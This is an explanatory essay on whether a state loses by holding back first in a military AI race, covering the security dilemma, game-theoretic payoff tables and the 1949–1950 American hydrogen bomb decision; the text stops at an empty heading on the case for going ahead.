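# Arms races and the cost of holding back first: the zero-sum argument for military AI competition

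## The case for racing and the objection to it

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up their weapons in response to each other. The standard examples are the contests between Britain and Germany over warships before the First World War and between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, officers and engineers have also spoken of an arms race in artificial intelligence, at first about AI in weapons and more recently about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. They have also applied an old argument to AI, that a state should not hold back while its rival keeps building because it will fall behind. Critics reply that this argument leaves out a choice besides winning and giving in, which is for both sides to hold back together.

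### Arms races, zero-sum contests and the security dilemma

Scholars who want to count arms races need a stricter definition. Michael Wallace proposed one in 1979, and Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied it to AI. Under Wallace's definition, two roughly comparable rivals must raise their military spending at the same time, abnormally fast, and because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending ordinarily grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent and may reach 25. Military AI did not meet this definition. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now old, but Scharre's other doubt still applies, that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and private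 firms do most of the investing. In political debate, "arms race" is used more loosely for any contest between states to stay ahead in a technology with military uses, and the argument for racing depends only on this looser meaning.

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so that no outcome is better for both. Chess is zero-sum, and so is the military balance between two states, taken by itself, since one can be ahead only if the other is behind. But states care about more than the balance. Two governments that each double their fleets end up with the same balance and less money, and both would have done better to build nothing. Scharre recalls that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and that the result was more suffering on both sides and no significant advantage for either. Neither race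 is zero-sum, because each leaves both sides worse off than they might have been.

Two states can get into such a contest even if both want only to be safe. Herz (1950) named this predicament in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups with no higher authority to protect them gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". The historian Herbert Butterfield, writing at about the same time, looked for a psychological cause. You know that you mean your neighbour no harm, but your neighbour cannot see inside your mind and so "can never have the same assurance of your intentions that you have" (quoted in E-International Relations). In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defines the dilemma as a situation in which many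 of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

Missile defence shows how the same equipment can be seen as defensive or offensive. The George W. Bush administration said it wanted interceptors to protect the United States from a small attack by a country such as Iran or North Korea. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) describes how critics in the countries that American missiles might target saw a different use for them. A country with both missiles and a shield could strike an enemy's arsenal first, then intercept the few surviving weapons fired in return.

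A government that sees its neighbour build something of this kind may mistake a frightened neighbour for an aggressor and arm, creating hostility where there was none. It may also make the opposite mistake and leave itself open to coercion. Jervis thought the British did this with Hitler, because their view of how the First World War began disposed them to believe that he wanted only to redress limited and legitimate grievances. The security dilemma explains how a race can start between states that would both rather avoid one, but it does not establish whether a given rival is such a state, so it is not by itself an argument for restraint.

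### The racing argument

Politicians tend to make the case for racing in one line. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Trump said in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collected and criticized several more such statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Vice President Vance feared that an American pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI run from Beijing). Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, held that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (AI whose aims do not quite match those of the people using it). Chuck Schumer, the senior Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would be behind everywhere. Even Anthropic, an American AI company that often warns of AI's dangers, holds that democracies must lead in AI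 and must not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology gives its owner a large military advantage.
2. The rival will build it whatever we do.
3. A state that falls behind cannot catch up again.
4. Nobody can check whether the rival is keeping a promise to stop.

Therefore the side that holds back first loses. Later sections test these premises against cases and refer to them by number.

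Premise 1 has some historical support. By the figures Scharre cites, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790, and China had about a third. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, its share was 62 per cent, China's was 6 and India's was less than 2. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than four fifths of the world's land. Europe's lead in a general-purpose technology had turned into military power, though over a century and through whole economies. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, raised a narrower, battlefield version of the premise when he asked what the United States would do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad.

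Premise 2 requires that the rival would keep building even if we stopped, not just that it is building now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in September 2026 proposed slowing AI development, called the chance that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal. Arbel and Tokson think the premise gets cause and effect partly backwards, because each country treats the other's spending as evidence of a race, and the leader's discoveries leak. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. On this account, the follower's speed depends a good deal on the leader's, though this does not show that the follower would stop if the leader did.

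The same leakiness counts against premise 3. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. If followers catch up that fast, a state that pauses for a few months has not lost for good, and premise 3 fails. But in May 2026 Arbel and Tokson named two technologies in which a lead has lasted for decades, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They conceded that AI might become another such technology if it became good enough to improve itself, since a small lead could then compound, although they expected shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this. By September, Amodei was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry. Premise 3 remains unsettled, but it is a more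 serious claim than the record of leaks up to 2025 would suggest.

As for premise 4, Scharre notes that AI systems are much harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles. Jervis adds that even an accurate count would not remove the uncertainty, because leaders cannot bind their successors. A rival that is sincere today may have different intentions or a different government in five years.

### Unilateral, conditional and mutual restraint

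"Holding back" can mean several policies. Restraint is unilateral when one side limits its own weapons or research without a matching commitment from the other, and pre-emptive if it begins before any agreement exists. It is conditional when a state offers to hold back only as long as its rival does too, and mutual once both sides have accepted such an offer and are holding back. The charge of "unilateral disarmament", which came up again in the 2026 debate, applies only to a state that stops alone.

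Suppose now that all four premises are true. A state that stops alone gives up a large advantage to a rival that carries on, and never gets it back. The argument works there, and it works without premise 4, because no promise is involved. A state that makes a conditional offer to the same rival gets no for an answer and goes on building. It has lost a little time at most. And where restraint is mutual the rival has stopped too, so the situation that makes holding back a loss does not arise. The conclusion is about going first, and a state can accept every word of it and still propose that both sides stop on the same day. (How bad it is to go first, and how tempting to cheat, depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes, which game theorists set out in payoff tables.)

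Only premise 4 bears on agreements. If a rival can pretend to have stopped, the side that keeps an agreement may be the only one holding back, and it will find out too late.

### Mutual restraint left off the list

One objection critics make to the racing argument is that it presents the choice as victory or surrender, which rules out mutual restraint before anyone has weighed it.

Jervis found a very clear example in a British army memorandum of 1903, written by an officer named W. G. Nicholson when Britain and Russia were both considering railways towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded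 that the balance favoured building. Jervis pointed out that Nicholson had left out a fourth possibility, that neither side builds. By Nicholson's own reckoning, this is better than both building, since it leaves the same balance and saves the money.

Much of the talk about AI ignores the possibility of both sides holding back. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that there could be no moratorium on AI without losing the edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He was comparing an American moratorium with none, and left out a moratorium in both countries. Arbel and Tokson argue that agreements on military AI and joint safety standards become thinkable again once people stop picturing a race. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, suggests that powers unwilling to sign a treaty could begin with voluntary steps, alone or in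 pairs, because all of them have an interest in avoiding accidents and unintended escalation.

A strong reply to this objection is that an option nobody can enforce may not be an option. No authority can hold states to a bargain, so, as Jervis wrote, policies that reward everyone when everyone cooperates "may bring disaster" when others do not. He used Rousseau's example of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay in place, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but one who doubts the others will go for the rabbit anyway, and voicing the doubt makes the others more likely to do the same. A government can likewise prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race. The objection therefore applies to people who, like Nicholson, never considered that option, but not to those who considered it and did not dare to rely on it. People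 in the second group need not believe that the contest is zero-sum.

The strength of the reply depends on premises 3 and 4 together. Railways are slow to build and hard to hide, so if Russia had broken an agreement over Seistan, Britain could have seen the track advancing and started laying its own. The missing option therefore seems to have been available. Jervis makes the general point that a state that can survive being cheated does not have to act on its first suspicion and can wait to see what the other side does. Inspection helps by giving warning, and breaking a large bargain into small steps helps because each violation then does little harm. The reply is strongest when cheating is invisible and a short lead is decisive, and those who want to race to superintelligence say that race meets both conditions.

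### A freeze that leaves one side behind

The other objection is that if both sides stop where they are while one is ahead, the side that is behind capitulates by accepting lasting inferiority.

Amodei's essay ends by calling for coordination with authoritarian governments, while recognizing that compliance would be difficult to verify. The essay also asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. Amodei expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper China Daily likened the plan to a club "whose membership rules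 have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

A ministry and state newspapers have their own reasons to say such things, and some of the experts they quoted attributed the essay to commercial fear of cheap Chinese models. But the objection does not depend on anyone's motives. Chinese officials can reason from the same four premises: the technology gives a large advantage, the Americans will build it whatever China does, a country that falls behind stays behind, and nobody can check American promises. Anyone in Washington who finds the racing argument convincing should expect Chinese officials to find it convincing too, and to refuse a freeze that keeps them second.

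The side that is ahead often cannot see this because its lead looks harmless to it. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He was right, but the Germans knew, as Jervis notes, that the British navy could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

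Inspection does not solve this problem, since a well-enforced freeze holds the weaker side in place more firmly than a poorly enforced one. But the objection also has a weakness. Rivals are rarely level, so a freeze on any date will favour somebody, and a government that refuses every freeze until it has caught up is itself making the argument for racing. A proposal can overcome both problems only if the leader gives up something the follower values. How the leader draws up the terms also affects whether anyone can check compliance. A scheme run by a closed group of states will struggle with verification as well as legitimacy, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, since a country that had no part in writing the rules has little reason to let inspectors in.

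## How payoffs decide whether holding back is a loss

When two governments each choose between racing and holding back, there are four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, only we race, or only we hold back. Game theorists give each side a payoff for each outcome, a number that represents how good the outcome is for that side, and work out which choice gets that side the higher payoff. The payoffs below are invented, and at first only their order matters. In each table our payoff comes first and the rival's second.

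### Four games

Suppose that in a zero-sum contest, we gain 2 and the rival loses 2 if only we race, and nothing changes if both sides race or both hold back.

| Zero-sum | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **We race** | +2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Racing gets us 2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival races. Racing is better either way, so it is the dominant strategy. A treaty would gain us nothing, since we get 0 whether both sides hold back or both race. Someone who believed that an arms race had these payoffs would be right not to consider mutual restraint as an option.

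But weapons cost something. In the blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher gives an example in which nuclear weapons cost 1 to build, and a country that gets them before its rival can take 2 from it. A country that builds alone ends up with 1 and its rival with −2. If both build, each has −1, and if neither does, each has 0. These are the zero-sum payoffs above, less 1 for whoever races, and that small deduction is enough to give the two sides a common interest. Add 3 to every number, which affects nobody's choice, and the result is this prisoner's dilemma:

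| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither talked. Racing is still the better choice for each state whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and if the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The racing argument is therefore right that holding back first is a loss, because a state that stops alone drops from 2 to 1. If both states kept an agreement to hold back, each would get 3 instead of 2, but either could get 4 by breaking it while the other complied.

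Now suppose that neither side wants to be the only one racing. Perhaps the weapons are expensive and a lead would not buy much, or perhaps the technology might destroy its owner along with everyone else. The two best outcomes change places, which makes a trust game:

| Trust game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, which has the payoffs of Rousseau's stag hunt, neither side has a dominant strategy. We do best by copying the rival, holding back if it holds back (4 instead of 3) and racing if it races (2 instead of 1). Once both sides are holding back, neither gains by racing, so an agreement to hold back needs no punishments to sustain it. But once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

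A single weapon can involve both games. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma but firing them as a trust game, provided that each side could retaliate after an attack and that striking first would weaken the retaliation. In its example, each side gets 0 if nobody fires, −2 if it fires alone, −4 if both fire and −5 if only the other does. Neither side wants to start, but each would rather fire than wait if it were sure the other was about to fire. So asking which game "the nuclear arms race" was is not very useful without saying whether the decision is to build or to fire.

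In deadlock, the two middle payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma change places, so that both sides would rather race each other than stop together:

| Deadlock | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

With these payoffs, racing is each government's best choice whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But here neither government would be better off if both held back, so neither would sign a treaty requiring it, even one with perfect inspection.

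One unwilling side is enough to produce a deadlock. Suppose that a race ends with one winner, and that winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and stopping together is worth 0. If the sides are evenly matched, the race is worth 0 on average to each, so any further loss from racing itself makes stopping better for both. If one side has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to that side and −4 to its rival, so it would refuse a freeze that the rival would welcome. The side that is behind can also refuse, if it expects to catch up and the freeze would keep it second permanently. If both governments are overconfident, each may refuse because it expects to win, although at least one of them is wrong.

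In all four games, a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. Racing yields 0 rather than −2 in the zero-sum game, 2 rather than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and 3 rather than 1 in deadlock. So anyone who accepts premise 2 of the racing argument, that the rival will build whatever we do, can conclude that we should race without claiming that the contest is zero-sum.

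Jervis points out an exception. If both sides fear a mutual race or a war more than anything else, even being exploited, they are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. If one driver is sure to keep going, it makes sense for the other to give in, so each side has a motive to look more determined than it is.

### How much trust is enough

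In a trust game the right choice depends on what we expect the rival to do. Let p be the probability, in our estimation, that it holds back. Our average payoff is then

- from holding back: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- from racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better when 1 + 3p is more than 2 + p, where p is the probability that the rival will hold back. This is true when p is more than 1/2, so we need only think the rival is more likely than not to hold back.

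If we were more vulnerable, the payoff for holding back alone might fall from 1 to −3, with every other payoff unchanged. Holding back would then be worth 4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3 on average, while racing would still be worth 2 + p. Holding back would be better only if 6p > 5, or p > 5/6.

Both governments in this example still rank mutual restraint above everything else, including a lead of their own, so neither has become greedier or more hostile. If each puts the chance that the other will hold back at 70 per cent, both hold back under the original payoffs and get 4 each. Under the new payoffs both race and get 2 each, and an outside observer who saw only the race might well conclude that they had wanted it all along. A more vulnerable state, one that stands to lose more by being the only one to hold back, has to be surer that its rival will hold back before it can risk doing so itself.

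The general rule has two ingredients. One is what we lose by being caught out, the payoff when both race minus the payoff when we hold back alone. Call it the exposure. The other is what we gain by joining a rival that holds back instead of exploiting it, the payoff when both hold back minus the payoff when we race alone. Call it the reward. Holding back pays when

p > exposure / (exposure + reward)

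In the first version, the reward and the exposure are both 1, so the threshold for p is 1/2. In the second, the exposure is 5 and the threshold rises to 5/6. If the exposure were 99, p would have to be more than 99 per cent, and no intelligence service is that certain. But a large enough reward can offset the exposure. If the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 4 to 8 and the vulnerable state still gets −3, the reward also becomes 5 and the threshold falls back to 1/2.

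Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. He noted that a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his friends. Among states, he compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions before acting. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so waiting might have been fatal. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which British leaders rejected. The two governments could have wanted peace equally and still adopted these different policies.

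A state may therefore have reason to make its rival safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better against attack. A Soviet government that was less afraid of losing its missiles would have less reason to fire them in a hurry. Jervis acknowledged that a state loses some of its power to coerce a rival by making it less vulnerable, and that the rival may take advantage of its new safety. Safety that comes from being stronger than everyone else does not help cooperation, because a state can use that strength against its neighbours, so they arm. Cooperation has the best chance when a state can survive being cheated but would suffer heavy losses over the long run if cooperation broke down.

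### When the game repeats

Arms races go on for years, and a government that cheats this year still has to deal with its rival next year. This can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two sides play the same game repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. δ is lower if a government is impatient or thinks the game may end soon.

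- Keeping to the bargain is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Breaking it is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiply both by (1 − δ), and keeping the bargain is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ. So the condition is

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in the round in which it cheats. The bottom is how far its payoff falls when the punishment starts. A government that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep the bargain, as long as it expects the other side to do so. If both sides know which round is the last, the bargain fails. Nobody can punish them after the last round, so they will race in it. That leaves no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

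Repetition does not remove the need for trust. Jervis remarks that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely can be analysed much like a stag hunt, and the totals below support this. They compare the conditional policy just described with racing in every round, at δ = 0.9. The left-hand column assumes that a state that has been cheated can start racing in the next round and catch up. The right-hand column assumes that the loss from one round is permanent, so the cheat gets 4 forever and its victim gets 1 forever.

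| Total payoff to us, δ = 0.9 | A lost round can be made up | A lost round is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back conditionally | 30 | 30 |
| We race, rival holds back conditionally | 22 | 40 |
| Both always race | 20 | 20 |
| We hold back conditionally, rival races | 19 | 10 |

The left-hand column has the payoff order of a trust game. The exposure is 1 and the reward is 8, so offering restraint is worthwhile even if the chance that the rival will return it is only slightly above 1/9. The right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma again. Cheating is worth 4/(1 − δ) and cooperating 3/(1 − δ), so cheating is better at every value of δ, because the victim can no longer punish it. Patience widens the gap, since a government that cares more about the future puts more value on controlling it.

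Most real cases must fall between these columns. Suppose a cheat keeps its lead for k rounds before the victim notices and catches up. Cooperation then requires δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, cooperation survives a lead of six years (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but not one of seven (about 0.48). Inspection reduces k by helping the victim notice sooner, and a research programme in reserve reduces it by helping the victim catch up sooner, so a state that is bad at one can partly make up for it with the other.

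In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest claim for a permanent loss. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as writing that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If he is right, k is infinite and repetition does not help. If followers keep catching up within months, as they did up to 2025, k is small. Much of the case for racing depends on which of these is true of superintelligence, which cannot be determined from the algebra alone.

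### Whether attack beats defence, and whether anyone can tell them apart

Geography and politics affect the payoffs, but Jervis gave most weight to two features of the weapons.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis split this into two questions. The first is whether we must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack us. If less, an arms race tends to die down, because each reaction is smaller than the move that set it off. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. When it is better to strike first, a crisis can turn into a war neither side planned. Wars in such periods are also short, so a country caught unprepared may lose before its factories can supply the army. An advantage for attack therefore raises the exposure and makes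 a lost round harder to make up.

The other feature is whether offensive arms look different from defensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons gives its neighbours a warning. This works on p, the estimate of what the rival will do, because purchases become evidence of intentions. Together the two features make four cases:

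| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and are tempted to strike first. | The security dilemma operates, but more weakly, and both sides can be fairly safe at once. Jervis thought most of history came closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed, so everyone has to watch for warnings. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

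The missiles of the 1970s show how much can depend on a technical detail. A government could use land-based missiles either to retaliate against cities or to destroy the other side's missiles before launch, so neither government could read the other's intentions from the number it built. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not be used to find other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening the other's submarines, and a government that wanted to show restraint could give up research on hunting submarines. But Jervis pointed out that a navy that does no such research cannot be confident that its own submarines are safe.

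Nuclear weapons also don't fit the ordinary meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Nobody could defend cities against them, but the fear of retaliation discouraged attack as well as a good defence would have. That is why critics could see the Bush administration's missile shield as offensive.

A treaty can change the balance on purpose. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. An American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases near Japan, so Japan's smaller navy could defend its home waters but could not win far from them. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's principle as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense" (quoted by Jervis). The objection that a freeze makes the weaker side capitulate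 is much less persuasive here, because Japan got security in return for accepting a smaller fleet. The arrangement lasted only as long as Japan was content with what it had, and by 1941 it was trying to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

Governments act on what they believe about these things, and they have been badly wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders expected attack to win quickly, as it had for Bismarck, so they bought arms, signed up allies in advance and rushed to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that Europe in those years would have been in the safest of his four cases if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. Between the wars the British and French expected defence to keep its advantage and thought a relaxed posture was safe, while Germany looked for and found ways to break a stalemate. So a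 government may race because it overestimates its exposure, or hold back because it underestimates it, and it may not discover the mistake until war comes.

AI is hard to place in this scheme, partly because the same system can search software for flaws to repair them or to break in. That puts it in the upper row, where arms look alike. Nobody knows yet whether it belongs on the left or the right.

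### What the superpowers wanted

All of this assumes that we know how each side ranks the outcomes. In a later article, *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis criticised this kind of work for taking preferences as given. For most of the Cold War, scholars who used game theory assumed that the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma. The psychologist Scott Plous tried to find out each side's preferences by asking.

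In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed members of the United States Senate about possible outcomes of the arms race. He could not survey Soviet leaders the same way, so he used stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. He then checked both sets of answers against the two governments' public statements. The answers fit what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which each player sees a different payoff table and neither table is correct, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players see the same table.

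He set out the definition in Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*. Both sides like mutual arms reductions best. Both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms. And each believes that the other would like best of all to be armed alone. One set of numbers that fits, using the games above, is this:

| Outcome for the side in question | What each side wants | What each side thinks the other wants |
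|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Each side has the payoffs of a trust game but thinks its opponent has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Racing dominates in a prisoner's dilemma, so each side sets p, the chance that the other holds back, to zero and races as well. Both get 2 when they could have had 4, and each takes the other's missiles as proof that it was right about the other's payoffs.

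For the 1993 article, Plous also asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders. He concluded that a perceptual dilemma was by then the better model, but accepted that the two governments' preferences had looked like a prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War. The Australian and Israeli answers are weaker evidence than the senators', because legislators in other countries can report how the superpowers looked from outside but have no special knowledge of what their leaders wanted.

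Jervis describes how such a mistake can sustain itself. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that is certain its good intentions are obvious will take every complaint as an admission of guilt. American opinion later softened. Jervis cites a finding from the 1970s that 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or only to expand.

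The obvious objection to Plous is that a senator loses nothing by telling a psychologist that mutual disarmament would be best, just as Soviet spokesmen lost nothing by telling the world. The tables strengthen this objection because, in both the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, we do better if the rival holds back, whatever we plan to do ourselves. A government that means to cheat therefore has as much reason to talk about peace as one that does not. Jervis even advises states that want cooperation to play down what they could gain by exploiting the other side and stress what they would gain from mutual restraint. Officials who followed his advice would give the answers Plous reports whether or not those answers were true.

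Some evidence from AI suggests that such answers are a poor guide to policy. A survey of the American public published in 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, asked people whether the United States should cooperate with China on AI and whether it should invest more in military AI. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so support for cooperation barely predicted whether someone also wanted to arm. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29 per cent also favoured the investment. They could hold both views sincerely and consistently, since someone in a trust game who doubts the rival would want both. But a leader with the same views would invest in military AI, and the rival would see only that investment.

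The surveys undermine the inference that the superpowers were in a prisoner's dilemma because both kept arming, since a player in a trust game also arms if it fears the other side will. They do not establish that the superpowers were in a trust game. Their evidence about what each side thought the other wanted may also be somewhat more reliable than their evidence about what each side wanted for itself, though a senator who votes for missiles has a motive to describe the enemy as greedy.

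A rival's actions can show which of the two games is being played even when its statements cannot. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) put some subjects in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma. Both groups kept competing against a strategy that maintained the status quo, but a series of disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from the subjects in the perceptual dilemma. Because Plous set the payoffs himself, the experiment cannot show what Soviet leaders wanted, but it suggests a way to find out. A rival that is only frightened should respond to a peaceful move that an aggressor would lose too much by faking, and the laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly support the predicted direction of that effect.

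Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit. The limit caps how much a state can lose by holding back first. If a state stops for good before it knows its rival's preferences, its outcome depends entirely on p. In a field where six months can be made up, it could instead stop for six months and accept a small loss to learn what p is.

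## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, ending a four-year American monopoly. President Truman announced the news on 23 September. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme. By 5 October he was urging the other four to make a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote in a memo, which McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, quoted in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Several of the country's leading physicists advised against it. For four months a small group of officials argued in secret over whether to hold back from a weapon that the Soviet Union might already be working on. Many of their papers are now public, so we can check what each proposed.

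### The question before the scientists

The Commission referred Strauss's proposal to its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The committee met on 29 and 30 October to advise whether to begin an "all-out" effort on a weapon that would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb and devastate 20 to 100 times the area.

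Atomic bombs split heavy atoms, while the Super would use an atomic bomb to start the fusion of light ones, mainly deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. In 1949 nobody knew how to make that work. The committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. It also thought that only a full explosion would show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, its builders could make the bomb larger by adding deuterium, limited only by what a plane or a ship could carry.

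No member endorsed the all-out effort, but they were not against nuclear weapons. The same report called for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and supported "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel strengthens an ordinary atomic explosion. They had not always opposed the Super, either. The physicist Enrico Fermi backed it during the war, turned against it late in 1945, and urged work on it again from early 1947 until the month of the meeting (Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989).

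### Two ways of not building it

The members agreed that the United States should not take the lead but disagreed about what it should promise. Six of the eight who attended, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the bomb. Their annex to the report begins with moral reasons, above all that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide". It also makes a military argument that challenges premise 1 of the racing argument (that the technology gives its owner a large advantage). The six thought that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, replying with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as replying with the Super. On that view, a country loses little by being the only one without the Super, so they asked Moscow for nothing in return and hoped to set limits on war "by example".

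Fermi and fellow physicist I. I. Rabi signed a separate annex. They condemned the bomb in stronger moral terms, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more guarded. They wanted the president to declare that starting such a programme was wrong, while inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop or build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test. If another country broke it, the United States could retaliate with its atomic stockpile.

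The majority would have bound the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, and only Fermi and Rabi proposed mutual restraint. Their minority annex does not specify what should follow a Soviet refusal, but the committee's joint report describes their proposed commitment as "conditional on the response of the Soviet government". Galison and Bernstein find that Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did. Rabi also wanted to build it only if an attempt at agreement failed, according to a review of Bundy's later book in The New York Review of Books.

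Their plan also answered premise 4, that nobody can check whether a rival has stopped, but only for testing. Nobody in Washington could have seen Soviet physicists doing calculations. But Stalin could not have relied on a bomb that had never been tested, and a test explosion was the one step other countries could detect.

### The case for going ahead

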